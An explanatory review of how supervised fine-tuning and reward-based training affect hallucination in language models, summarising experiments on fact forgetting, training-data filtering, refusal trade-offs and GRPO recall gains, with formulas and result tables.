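# Combining supervised fine-tuning with reward-based optimisation to reduce hallucination in language models

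## Hallucination and the two training stages

A large language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each from a probability distribution. Some of this text is false, or unsupported by the document the model is supposed to report on, but reads as fluently as the rest. Researchers call this hallucination. One way to reduce it is to change how the model is trained. After a very long first phase, in which the model learns to predict text, developers usually train it in two further stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In reward-based optimisation, which includes reinforcement learning (RL), a person or a program scores the model's answers, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Both stages affect how often the model hallucinates, and sometimes they make it hallucinate more.

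### Claims from memory and claims about a text

A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact but that is false or not supported by a source the model was given. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) defines it similarly, as fluent, well-formed text that is inaccurate or lacks outside evidence.

The two halves of that definition describe different failures. When nobody supplies a document, the model must rely on its parametric knowledge, which *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) defines as knowledge stored in a model's parameters, as opposed to passages retrieved for it. A false claim the model makes this way is an extrinsic hallucination. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks about a Hong Kong bookstore named Storyhouse. The shop doesn't exist, but the model describes its collection of novels. An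 intrinsic hallucination is a claim unfaithful to a text the model has been given. In another example from *HalluLens*, the user supplies a passage that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars and asks where the Games took place according to the passage. The model answers Paris, which is true but still a hallucination because the question was about the passage.

The terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" have changed meaning, which matters when comparing papers. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) recounts that in the original 2023 usage, intrinsic errors contradicted the input text, and extrinsic errors added something nobody could verify from it. A bare question has no input text, so the distinction doesn't apply cleanly to chatbots. Alansari and Luqman keep the older sense. Their example of an extrinsic hallucination is a correct answer about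 who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, with a remark that the author finished the manuscript in 1797. The remark may well be true, but the reference text doesn't contain it.

Bang and colleagues redefine extrinsic hallucination as inconsistency with the training data and separate it from factual error. For example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 might name Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. After the Paris Games that answer is wrong, but it agrees with the training data, so by their definition it isn't a hallucination. The distinction is sensible but hard to apply, because outsiders can rarely search a model's training data. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in, assuming that most advanced models trained on it. In practice, a false answer from memory counts as extrinsic whatever its cause, and the definition above follows that practice. A grounded answer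 is the opposite of both failures, because its claims rest on what the model has reliably learned or on a source available to it.

### Imitation, then reward

Language models are usually trained in three steps. The first is pre-training on billions to trillions of tokens, which supplies most of the parametric knowledge. SFT and reward-based optimisation follow. Developers mostly run these two one after the other, according to *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

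SFT starts from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of prompts $x$ with reference answers $y$, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model, with weights $\theta$, gives to the whole answer $y$. In RL, $\pi_\theta$ is called the policy. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so minimising the loss means raising the probability of each reference token given the reference tokens before it. In use, though, the model continues from its own tokens, which may already include a mistake. Jiang and colleagues compare SFT to behaviour cloning in robotics, where errors can likewise compound once the learner departs from the expert's behaviour.

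The RL stage has no reference answer to copy. Its objective, which training maximises, is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\!\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right).$$

The average runs over the prompts $x$ in the dataset and over answers $y$ that the policy itself now generates. Each sampled answer is called a rollout. The reward $r$ may come from a verifier (a program or model that decides whether an answer is right) or from a reward model trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. The KL penalty is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the policy matches a fixed reference model, normally the SFT model, and grows as the policy moves away from it. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily the penalty counts against the reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma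 et al., 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on answers like those it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

This objective has an exact solution, and it is worth seeing because it shows what a reward can and can't do:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(r(x,y)/\beta\right).$$

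Suppose the SFT model answers a question correctly 25% of the time, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $\beta = 0.5$. The exponential multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^2 \approx 7.4$, from 1:3 to about 2.5:1, which raises accuracy on that question to about 71%. In this idealised solution, the reward only shifts probability among answers the SFT model could already give, so an answer with probability zero stays at zero. Real training changes weights that all prompts share, so it only approximates the formula, and its effect on questions outside the training set has to be measured experimentally.

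Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same objective without any sampling during training: from pairs of a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(s_w - s_l)\big)\right],$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the amounts by which the log-probabilities of $y_w$ and $y_l$ under the policy exceed those under the reference model.

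### One question, four rollouts

RL algorithms differ mainly in how they decide whether a reward was better or worse than expected. That difference is the advantage. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) gets it by comparison: it samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same prompt, scores each, and computes

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Training then raises the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others. A clipping rule limits how much one update can change any of these probabilities.

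Suppose the policy is asked who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. One of its four rollouts gives the correct answer, Michio Sugeno, and the other three name other people, so the verifier gives rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. Subtracting the mean reward of 0.25 leaves $+0.75$ for the correct rollout and $-0.25$ for each wrong one. Dividing by the standard deviation of about 0.43 gives roughly $+1.73$ and $-0.58$. The update therefore makes "Michio Sugeno" more likely and each of the three wrong names less likely. It lowers the probability of those particular names because the model generated them.

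SFT on the same question would directly raise only the probability of "Michio Sugeno". The wrong names would lose some probability because the total has to stay at one, but the model never has to produce them, and nobody scores them. If the model tends to guess one particular wrong name, SFT has no separate step that would reveal this.

The two methods also behave very differently on facts the model barely knows. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that when all of the samples solve a problem, or none do, every advantage is zero and the only remaining gradient comes from the KL term. If the model would name Sugeno once in a thousand tries, four rollouts will all be wrong more than 99% of the time, and when they are, GRPO learns nothing from the question. By contrast, Jiang and colleagues show that the SFT gradient equals an RL gradient with a reward of $1/\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for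 reproducing the reference answer and zero for anything else. The implied reward is 4 for an answer with a probability of one in four, and 1,000 for an answer with a probability of one in a thousand. SFT therefore pushes the model hardest towards the statements it has least basis for making, which is one reason to suspect that SFT itself can cause hallucination.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older standard, uses the same clipping but gets its advantages from a second network, the value model or critic, which learns to predict the reward still to come at each token. In the example, the critic might expect 0.25 at the start and 0.9 once the rollout has reached "Michio", so most of the credit goes to the token that decided the answer. GRPO drops the critic, which saves compute and memory, as *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) notes, but it learns nothing from groups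 with identical rewards. *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) identifies another drawback, which is that GRPO cannot assign credit within an episode without a critic. Every token of a rollout gets the same advantage. This hardly matters for a two-word answer, but when a page of biography contains one false date, a single score for the whole page pushes the true sentences and the false one in the same direction.

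### Counting errors

A model can answer a short factual question correctly, answer it incorrectly, or decline to answer (abstain). Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) used these three categories to grade answers in SimpleQA, the test set they introduced in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. One of their examples asks which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina in the 2022 men's World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is correct and "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect. An answer that names both but adds that the model isn't sure about van Dijk is also incorrect, because hedging doesn't remove the contradiction. "I don't know" and advice to look it up both count as not attempted.

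Whether an answer counts as wrong or as an abstention depends on the grader's instructions. In the original scheme, an answer that omits part of the reference without contradicting it is graded "not attempted". *Cortex* (2026), a paper on moving context into a model's weights, uses the same three grades, but its grading prompt counts incomplete answers as "incorrect". If a question asks for an exact day, the reply "October 2018" could be an abstention under the original instructions and an error under the newer ones.

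Two percentages summarise the three outcomes. One is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The other is the share of *attempted* questions that it answers correctly, which a model can raise by attempting fewer. In 2024, these measures ranked two models, both long since superseded, in opposite orders. GPT-4o answered 38.2% of SimpleQA correctly, against 28.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But it also got 60.8% wrong, against 36.1%, because it almost never abstained, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 35% of the questions. Assessing hallucination therefore requires the rates of all three outcomes. Wei and colleagues also describe a score that subtracts $p$ points for each wrong answer. At $p = 9$, a model scores above zero only if more than 90% of the answers it attempts are right.

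Long answers need a different measure, since one paragraph can hold dozens of claims, some true and some not. Even sentences are too coarse: Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. They split each answer $y$ into a list $\mathcal{A}_y$ of atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each, and check every one against a chosen knowledge source $\mathcal{C}$. Factual precision is the share that passes:

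$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}_y|}\sum_{a\in\mathcal{A}_y}\mathbb{I}\left[a \text{ is supported by } \mathcal{C}\right].$$

A model's score is the average over the prompts it answers, excluding abstentions. Min and colleagues acknowledge that the formula measures precision but not recall. A biography with 24 supported facts out of 30 scores 80%, while one with only five facts, all supported, scores 100%. When the score is used for evaluation, a second number, such as the count of supported facts, can expose this limitation. Using factual precision as a training reward gives the model an incentive to write less.

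Four tests recur in the experiments:

- SimpleQA has 4,326 short questions with one undisputed answer each, selected because at least one of four OpenAI model answers got them wrong. Its authors put the benchmark's own error rate at around 3%.
- TriviaQA is older and easier. Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *TriviaQA*, took about 95,000 question-answer pairs from quiz websites and gathered evidence documents for them; without the documents, it tests memory.
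- PopQA, the dataset that *When Not to Trust Language Models* introduced, has about 14,000 questions generated from the database Wikidata, many of them about obscure people and things. It marks an answer correct if any part of it matches an accepted one, so it can't tell a wrong answer from an abstention.
- Biography writing is the task behind FActScore. The model gets a request for the biography of a named person, and human annotators or an automatic checker compare each claim with Wikipedia.

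Wei and colleagues leave open whether short-answer results carry over to long text, and there is some reason to doubt that they do. In the biographies that Min and colleagues examined, facts near the end were wrong considerably more often than facts near the beginning, a pattern that cannot appear in a two-word answer.

Suppose an SFT model gets 40 out of 100 questions right and 60 wrong, and after further training it gets only 20 wrong. It may now get 80 right, in which case the training has brought out knowledge that the SFT model failed to use. It may still get 40 right and abstain on the other 40. Or it may get 25 right and abstain on 55, so that it no longer correctly answers at least 15 questions it used to get right. In all three cases, hallucinations fall by two-thirds. In long answers, the same reduction can come from vaguer claims or from errors that the checker misses. The question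 about combining SFT with rewards is which of these outcomes the training produces, and which examples and reward signals lead to more grounded answers instead of fewer or vaguer ones.

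## How supervised fine-tuning can cause hallucination

The best-known explanation of why SFT might cause hallucination comes from a 2023 talk by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. He argued that imitation trains a model to answer questions whether or not it knows the answers. Later experiments found a second problem, which is that as a model learns new facts from its training examples, it starts to get wrong some questions that it used to get right. The two problems have different causes, though people often treat them as one, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the other.

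### Imitating someone who knows more

Schulman pictures a pre-trained model as holding a rough graph of facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that reads answers off that graph. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported his two examples. In the first, the model is trained to answer "Sci-Fi" when asked for the genre of *Star Wars*. That fact is already in its graph from pre-training, so the example only teaches the model to answer questions from the graph. In the second, the model is trained to answer *Solo* when asked for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo. If the pre-training data never mentioned the film, the model can fit this true answer only by producing a name that nothing in its graph supports.

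What the model learns from the second example depends on how it generalises. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, a long restatement of Schulman's argument, considers two cases. The model may memorise that one question and its answer, which does little harm or good. Or it may pick up a general habit of supplying a plausible name when it has none. Developers want SFT to generalise, so they can't rely on the harmless case. They could leave out every question beyond the model's knowledge, but they don't know which questions those are. Goldberg thinks the argument provably holds. That seems too strong, since only an experiment can show which habit the model picks up.

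The trainer's ignorance can also cause the opposite error. If the example answer to a question is "I don't know" but the model knows the answer, imitation teaches the model to withhold it. Goldberg raises this risk for models that train on another model's output. Even when the teacher's examples are all honest and correct, the student learns to make up facts that only the teacher knew, and it may learn to abstain on questions that only the teacher couldn't answer.

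The post *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* makes a more general version of the argument, which is easy to put in symbols. Let $z$ be whatever the person writing the answers knows and the model doesn't, and let $\pi_H(y \mid x, z)$ be the probability that this person gives answer $y$ to question $x$. The model sees only $x$, and it reaches the lowest possible SFT loss with

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, \pi_H(y \mid x, z).$$

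This amounts to guessing $z$ and answering as confidently as someone who had observed it. Suppose the model gives a 30% chance to one film title and spreads the rest over others. It will name that title in 30% of its answers and sound certain every time. Its probabilities may be accurate over many samples, but a user who reads one answer can't see that. The model imitates refusals too. If the human writers decline 5% of questions, the best imitator also declines about 5%, choosing questions that people tend not to know the answer to.

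Readers of Goldberg's post raised two good objections. The first was that in OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT, the SFT models hallucinated less than both the base models and the models further trained with RL. Another reader replied that the advantage over RL held only for the largest model, but the result still doesn't fit a simple account in which SFT causes hallucinations and RL removes them. The second objection was that Schulman's argument assumes a fixed graph. Ordinary fine-tuning changes all of the model's weights, so training on the *Solo* question may add the fact to the model, and later answers to that question would then not be guesses.

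### What happens to the facts it already knew

Whether adding facts is harmless is an empirical question, and Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran the founding experiment on it in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* To find out which training facts were new to a model, they put each question to it many times, with different solved examples in the prompt, and sorted the facts into four classes:

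- *HighlyKnown*: the model's top answer is correct every time.
- *MaybeKnown*: the top answer is correct with some prompts and wrong with others.
- *WeaklyKnown*: the top answer is never correct, although the right answer does turn up among the less likely ones.
- *Unknown*: the model never produces the right answer.

They found that hallucinations increased as the fine-tuned models learned the Unknown facts.

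Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, rebuilt this experiment to find the cause. Their training set had 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts, all simple relations such as the country a place is in or the language of a book. They tested the model on other HighlyKnown facts, which they had left out of the training set. They define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning.

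The main model was Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. In the first one or two passes through the data, it learned the question-and-answer format and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. Then it began to learn the Unknown facts, and accuracy on the held-out ones fell by about 15 points. This fall didn't happen when the researchers left the Unknown facts out of the training set, so fine-tuning alone did not cause it. Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, scored 11 to 12 points lower than when trained on known facts alone. The small model's accuracy fell further on facts it only half knew, from about 64% to 43% on held-out MaybeKnown questions.

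Kaplan and colleagues then tried to prevent the loss. A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and seem to store much of the factual knowledge. They froze one kind and trained the other. They also tried LoRA, a common method that restricts fine-tuning to a small set of added weights, and self-distillation, which penalises the model for drifting away from an earlier copy of itself. These are the final results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model:

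| Training method | New facts learned | Held-out known facts answered correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard SFT | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Standard SFT, known facts only | none in the data | 95.8% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| LoRA (best setting) | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

Training only the attention layers protects old facts because the model hardly learns any new ones. This suits a developer who wants to teach only a format or a tone. The method may not work for larger models. Kaplan and colleagues report in an appendix that restricting training to the attention block did not prevent forgetting, and that they had to train only one of its weight matrices. This seems to conflict with the table, where training the whole block does protect old facts.

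Self-distillation is more interesting because the model keeps nearly all of both. The researchers first train on known facts for one pass, so that the model learns the format, and freeze a copy of it as the teacher. They then train on everything with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\!\left(\pi_{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\right),$$

where the second term compares the two models' predictions at every token of the training text. It resembles the KL penalty in RL, but RL measures the drift on answers that the policy itself samples, and with the two distributions in the opposite order. It may seem odd that a model can learn a fact while staying close to a teacher that doesn't know it. At $\lambda = 1$ the SFT term is strong enough to win on the answer itself, and the penalty mostly preserves how the model ranks the other plausible answers. In a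 related test, a penalty on only the teacher's 76 most likely tokens protected old facts about as well as the full one. With 76 random tokens instead, the model forgot as much as under standard SFT.

The experiments above used short, clean facts. For a more realistic test, Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the small model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions and answers. Under standard SFT, held-out factual accuracy rose from about 82% to a peak of 86.9%, then fell to 79.5%. Self-distillation ended at 85.2% and attention-only training at 86.0%. An automatic judge rated the self-distilled model's answers about as highly as those from standard SFT, and the attention-only model's slightly lower. The headline loss of 7.4 points is measured from the peak. Compared with the model before fine-tuning, standard SFT lost 2.6 points, or about six of the 229 test questions. The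 direction agrees with the controlled experiment, but the effect looks modest on real instruction data, and stopping at the peak would have improved accuracy.

### Bergadena and Loc_fcfb46ee

Kaplan and colleagues compare three possible explanations for the forgetting. The first, from Schulman, is that the model learns to answer whether or not it has learned the relevant facts, and its answers gradually depend less on the facts it has learned. The second is that the model has limited capacity, so new facts displace old ones. The third is that new facts interfere with similar old ones, because the model represents similar things in similar ways.

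To separate these possible causes, they invented places and assigned each to a real country. Half of the experiments used names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. The others used random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question, the possible answers and the number of facts were the same in both. If the cause were a habit of answering or a lack of capacity, training on either kind of name should do similar damage.

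After training on a million invented facts with realistic names, the model's accuracy on real places was 39 points below its peak. With random identifiers, the drop was between 0 and 4 points at every scale from a thousand facts to a million, even though the model learned all of the new facts in both cases. Another test used names with one or two pieces replaced by random tokens. At 10,000 facts, accuracy fell by 2.1 points with random identifiers, 3.8 and 7.2 points with the two kinds of partly random names, and 10.3 points with realistic names. The loss was larger for names whose representations in the untrained model were closer to those of real cities.

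A small piece of algebra shows why similarity would matter. Suppose the model stores facts as links between a vector $k$ for the subject and a vector $u$ for the answer. One training step on a new fact, with subject $j$, answer $a$ and learning rate $\eta$, changes the score of any answer $y$ for an old subject $h$ by

$$\Delta s_y(h) = \eta\, \langle u_y,\, u_a - \bar{u} \rangle \cdot \langle k_j, k_h \rangle,$$

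where $\bar{u}$ is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction. The last factor is the overlap between the two subjects. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore pushes Milan towards Greece too, because the model represents both as city names. Learning the same about Loc_fcfb46ee pushes just as hard, but Milan has little overlap with it and barely moves. An old fact is lost once such pushes add up to more than the model's original margin of confidence in it. That would also explain why half-known facts suffered most. Kaplan and colleagues present this as a qualitative account that predicts which facts suffer more, without predicting by how much.

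The evidence for interference is strong, at least for facts of this kind. The evidence against a capacity limit is a bit weaker, because a million short facts may not be enough to fill the model's capacity.

### Schulman's argument after Kaplan

Kaplan and colleagues write that their result is hard to reconcile with a purely behavioural account, and for the loss of known facts that seems right. But Schulman's argument was about questions that the model can't answer, and the experiment tested only questions the model had answered reliably before, so the result doesn't show that the behavioural explanation is wrong.

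The model that learned a million random identifiers still places Milan in Italy. If asked about an identifier that wasn't in the training data, it would very likely name a country, because every training example ended with one. The same goes for self-distillation, where even the teacher has learned to answer everything. A model could score perfectly on the held-out test and still invent an answer to every question outside its knowledge.

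A test of Schulman's claim has to change only whether the training answers lie within the model's knowledge, then count refusals and errors on unfamiliar questions. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) come close to such a test. They split training answers into single claims and checked which ones the base model could recall by itself. Then they built three training sets from the same prompts, each with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. The model knew all of the factual claims in the first set's answers, half of those in the second and none in the third.

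The researchers then asked each model for biographies of 500 people, many of them obscure. The model trained only on known claims declined 214 requests, the one trained on half known claims declined 13, and the one trained on no known claims declined 4. All three were trained on the same number of refusals, so that can't explain the difference. A plausible explanation is that a lack of knowledge reliably predicted a refusal in the first training set, but no longer did in the other two, which included answers to many questions beyond the model's knowledge. Forgetting could explain the lower accuracy of the models trained on those two sets, but it doesn't obviously explain why they refused so rarely.

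This is one experiment on one 4-billion-parameter model, and the answers in the all-known set were also somewhat longer. Still, the refusal counts are about what we would expect from Schulman's argument. The most likely explanation is that interference damages what the model knew, and that imitating claims it doesn't know also teaches it to guess about the rest. Kang and colleagues (2024) studied the same question by varying the answers attached to unfamiliar training examples.

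### Training only on what the model can recall

If unknown claims in the training answers cause the guessing, the obvious remedy is to remove them. Becker and colleagues compare several ways to do this, two of them new. They use 3,468 conversations from Open Assistant, a set of prompts and answers that volunteers wrote.

In *Evidence Rewrite*, the base model answers each factual prompt. A stronger model splits that answer into claims and checks them against Wikipedia, and a rewriter composes a new training answer from the claims that pass. The new answer therefore contains true claims that the base model produced itself.

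*Recall Rewrite* edits the original human answer to remove factual claims the base model doesn't know. For each claim, a stronger model writes five differently worded questions, and the base model answers each of them twice. The claim counts as known if at least two of the five questions get an answer that implies it and no more than two get an answer that contradicts it. If too little is left to answer the prompt after the unknown claims are removed, the rewriter writes a refusal. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, about 79% of the factual claims remained.

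On WildHalu, a test with 500 real-world entities, the share of supported claims rose from 76.6% under standard SFT to 80.1% with Evidence Rewrite and 84.2% with Recall Rewrite. The differences are larger on biographies. Becker and colleagues report the number of supported claims and their share of the total, which give a rough count of each model's unsupported claims. The comparison includes two older methods. FLAME trains on the base model's own answers without checking them, and UNITcut deletes claims that the base model gives a low probability.

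| Training data | Refusals (of 500) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims (approx.) | Share supported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original answers | 4 | 5,061 | 9,000 | 36.0% |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | 9,800 | 34.0% |
| UNITcut | 3 | 5,043 | 6,100 | 45.1% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | 5,000 | 42.3% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 2,000 | 56.2% |

Recall Rewrite removes more than three quarters of the unsupported claims, but also about half of the supported ones. UNITcut removes only a third of the unsupported claims but keeps almost all of the supported ones. Which is better depends on how much a user minds an error compared with a missing answer. Becker and colleagues are open about this trade-off, but their headline score obscures it because they use a version of FActScore that counts a refusal as fully supported, while the original leaves refusals out. On their version,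 Recall Rewrite scores 76.4, against 34.1 for standard SFT, but about 50 of its points come from its 252 refusals. The biographies it did write average about 52%, and even that figure overstates its accuracy, since its refusals were mostly for people about whom standard SFT hallucinated.

Recall Rewrite also refused prompts it should have answered. On a set of questions in which random nouns had been replaced with invented ones, it refused 79% of the unanswerable questions, up from 51% under standard SFT. But 37% of its refusals were on questions that did have an answer, compared with 32% under standard SFT. It also refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, and most of those asked for creative writing, which usually doesn't depend on factual knowledge.

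Filtering out only some of the unknown claims seems to help little. In the experiment with three training sets, the share of supported claims in biographies was 51.8% with only known claims, 39.5% with half and 39.1% with none. If that holds generally, a filter has to catch nearly all of the unknown claims to make much difference. That is a problem for large datasets, because Recall Rewrite needs ten sampled answers for every claim and a strong model to judge them. Training on familiar facts alone may also make the model worse at recalling facts it knows less well. In the experiments of Kaplan and colleagues, it cut accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts from about 16% to below 5%, whereas standard SFT on the full mixture left it at about 14%.

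### Softer targets and refusals by example

Deleting claims changes the training data. A developer can also keep the data and change how strongly the model learns from each part of it. Xu, Zheng and Song (2026), in *PRISM*, give each sentence of a training answer a risk score between 0 and 1 for how poorly supported it is. A sentence that depends on a riskier earlier one inherits the higher score. On the words that state facts in these sentences, they add a penalty to the usual loss,

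$$-\lambda\, \alpha_t \log(1 - p_t),$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of the target token and $\alpha_t$ is the risk score. SFT pushes $p_t$ up and the penalty pulls it back, so the model still learns the sentence but with less confidence. The penalty applies only if the target is already the model's first choice and would remain so after its probability is scaled down in line with the risk.

These conditions limit what the method can do about Schulman's problem. When a fact is new to the model, the target usually isn't the most probable token, so the model at first learns the fact through ordinary SFT. The penalty can only start once the target has become the most probable token. For a sentence with the maximum risk score, the formula gives no penalty, because scaling the target's probability down to zero would always make another token more probable.

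PRISM's gains over standard SFT were small. Averaged over three factual tests, they were 0.5 points on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, 2.8 on the 8-billion version and 1.4 on Llama 3.1. The smallest gain is hard to distinguish from noise, since the same model with $\lambda = 0.01$ or $0.5$ scored below plain SFT. In two of the tests, PopQA and TriviaQA, Xu and colleagues gave the model five retrieved passages with each question. Those scores therefore depend on how well the model uses the passages as much as on its recall, and they don't measure whether it would abstain when it lacks the answer.

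The most direct approach is to put admissions of uncertainty into the training data. R-Tuning, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2023, had the model answer each training question before fine-tuning. If the answer was wrong, the model was then trained to say that it was unsure. SEAL, a later method that Xu and colleagues use as a baseline, adds a special "reject" token to the vocabulary so the model can assign probability to rejecting a target that doesn't match its knowledge.

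Methods like R-Tuning do help with the trainer's ignorance of what the model knows, because they measure this before deciding what to teach it. But the measurement goes out of date during training. In the main experiment of Kaplan and colleagues, a model given standard SFT on new facts lost about one in six of the held-out answers it had right at its peak, so a "known" label on the lost facts would by then be wrong. The measurement also counts lucky guesses as knowledge. And the model still has to work out from a limited number of examples what the refused questions have in common. Goldberg points out that it might learn never to answer questions about people, a rule that would fit many of the examples but isn't the intended one. Schulman expected imitation to be enough to teach a model how to express uncertainty, but he proposed RL to teach it when to do so.

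## What a reward for correct answers alone changes

A model can't learn when to express uncertainty from the simplest reward, which gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. Under this reward, "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer. Training on it tends to make the model recall more of what it learned in pre-training and stop declining questions. *KARL* (2026) reports both effects on factual questions, where accuracy rose and abstention disappeared.

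### Better recall

Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, tested the effect on recall alone. They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions without any reasoning steps, so better reasoning couldn't explain a better score. They also removed every test question they found to cover the same fact as a training question. A larger model, Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion parameters, judged whether each answer was correct, both for the reward and for the final test.

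The researchers compared GRPO against SFT on the reference answers, rejection fine-tuning, and DPO. In rejection fine-tuning, the model answers each question five times and trains on one of its correct answers, and the updated model then repeats the process. For DPO, they paired each question's reference answer with the model's most frequent wrong answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Llama 3.1 8B. Natural Questions is a set of questions that people typed into Google.

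| Training method | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | SimpleQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 63.5 | 30.2 | 23.5 | 5.4 |
| SFT | 62.4 | 29.5 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 65.2 | 36.7 | 27.8 | 5.5 |
| DPO | 64.4 | 30.5 | 24.5 | 5.1 |
| RL (GRPO) | 69.9 | 46.4 | 31.4 | 4.7 |

RL gained 16 points on Natural Questions, where SFT and DPO barely changed the score. It also gained 13 and 14 points on the other two models and 15 on a 72-billion-parameter model. The gap between SFT and RL was smaller on PopQA, where SFT gained 6.0 points compared with RL's 7.9, and 5.1 compared with 5.3 on the Qwen model. Yang and colleagues describe the benefit of SFT as limited, which doesn't fit these PopQA results. PopQA's questions follow a few fixed patterns, which may make them easier to learn from examples.

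Some of the measured gain probably comes from phrasing. To check the judge, human annotators marked 100 answers from before RL and 100 from after it. The annotators accepted 56 of the first set and 64 of the second, a gain of 8 points, while the judge accepted 45 and 59, a gain of 14. The judge never accepted an answer that the annotators rejected, so there is no sign that the models learned to get wrong answers accepted. But it rejected fewer correct answers after RL, presumably because the models had learned to phrase them in a way that was easier to match with the reference. The samples are too small for a reliable correction, but the true improvement in recall is likely smaller than the gain in the table.

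### Answers the model could already give

To find out where the extra correct answers came from, Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each test question from the model before RL and counted the correct ones. They then looked at the questions this model got wrong under greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. After RL, the model correctly answered about 52% of these questions when 9 to 16 of the samples had been correct, and still answered 6% to 13% correctly when none had been.

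Giving the models several tries shows the same shift. After RL, one or two tries often found the correct answer as reliably as 16 or 32 tries did before. With 256 tries, the gap between the models before and after RL had mostly closed. This fits the exact solution of the RL objective, in which a reward only moves probability among answers that the model could already give. The result is weaker evidence that the model *knew* those answers, because a model that has to name a country or a year will sometimes guess the right one by chance in 256 tries.

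The hardest training questions were the most useful. About 18% of the training questions had no correct answer in 128 samples, and training on these alone recovered 83% of the full gain. The claim in the paper's abstract that they "drive" 83% of the gain overstates the result. Training on an equally large set of questions with 3 to 64 correct samples recovered 70%, so the two contributions overlap.

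These questions can still teach the model something, even though GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every rollout is wrong. Suppose the model has a 0.5% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt. More than half of such questions would show no correct answer in 128 samples. Training samples five rollouts per question in each of eight passes, and there is about an 18% chance that at least one of those 40 rollouts is correct. GRPO then reinforces that rare answer strongly, and as the model's recall improves in general, it becomes able to answer more of these questions.

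This process never started on SimpleQA, where no method changed any model's accuracy by as much as one point. The Llama model still answered about 95% of the questions incorrectly after RL. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the scarcity of correct rollouts. A strict reward caused a similar failure on Natural Questions. When the reward required an exact match with the reference answer, Llama reached only 32.1%, because many correct answers that were worded differently received no reward.

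### Navigation or practice at guessing

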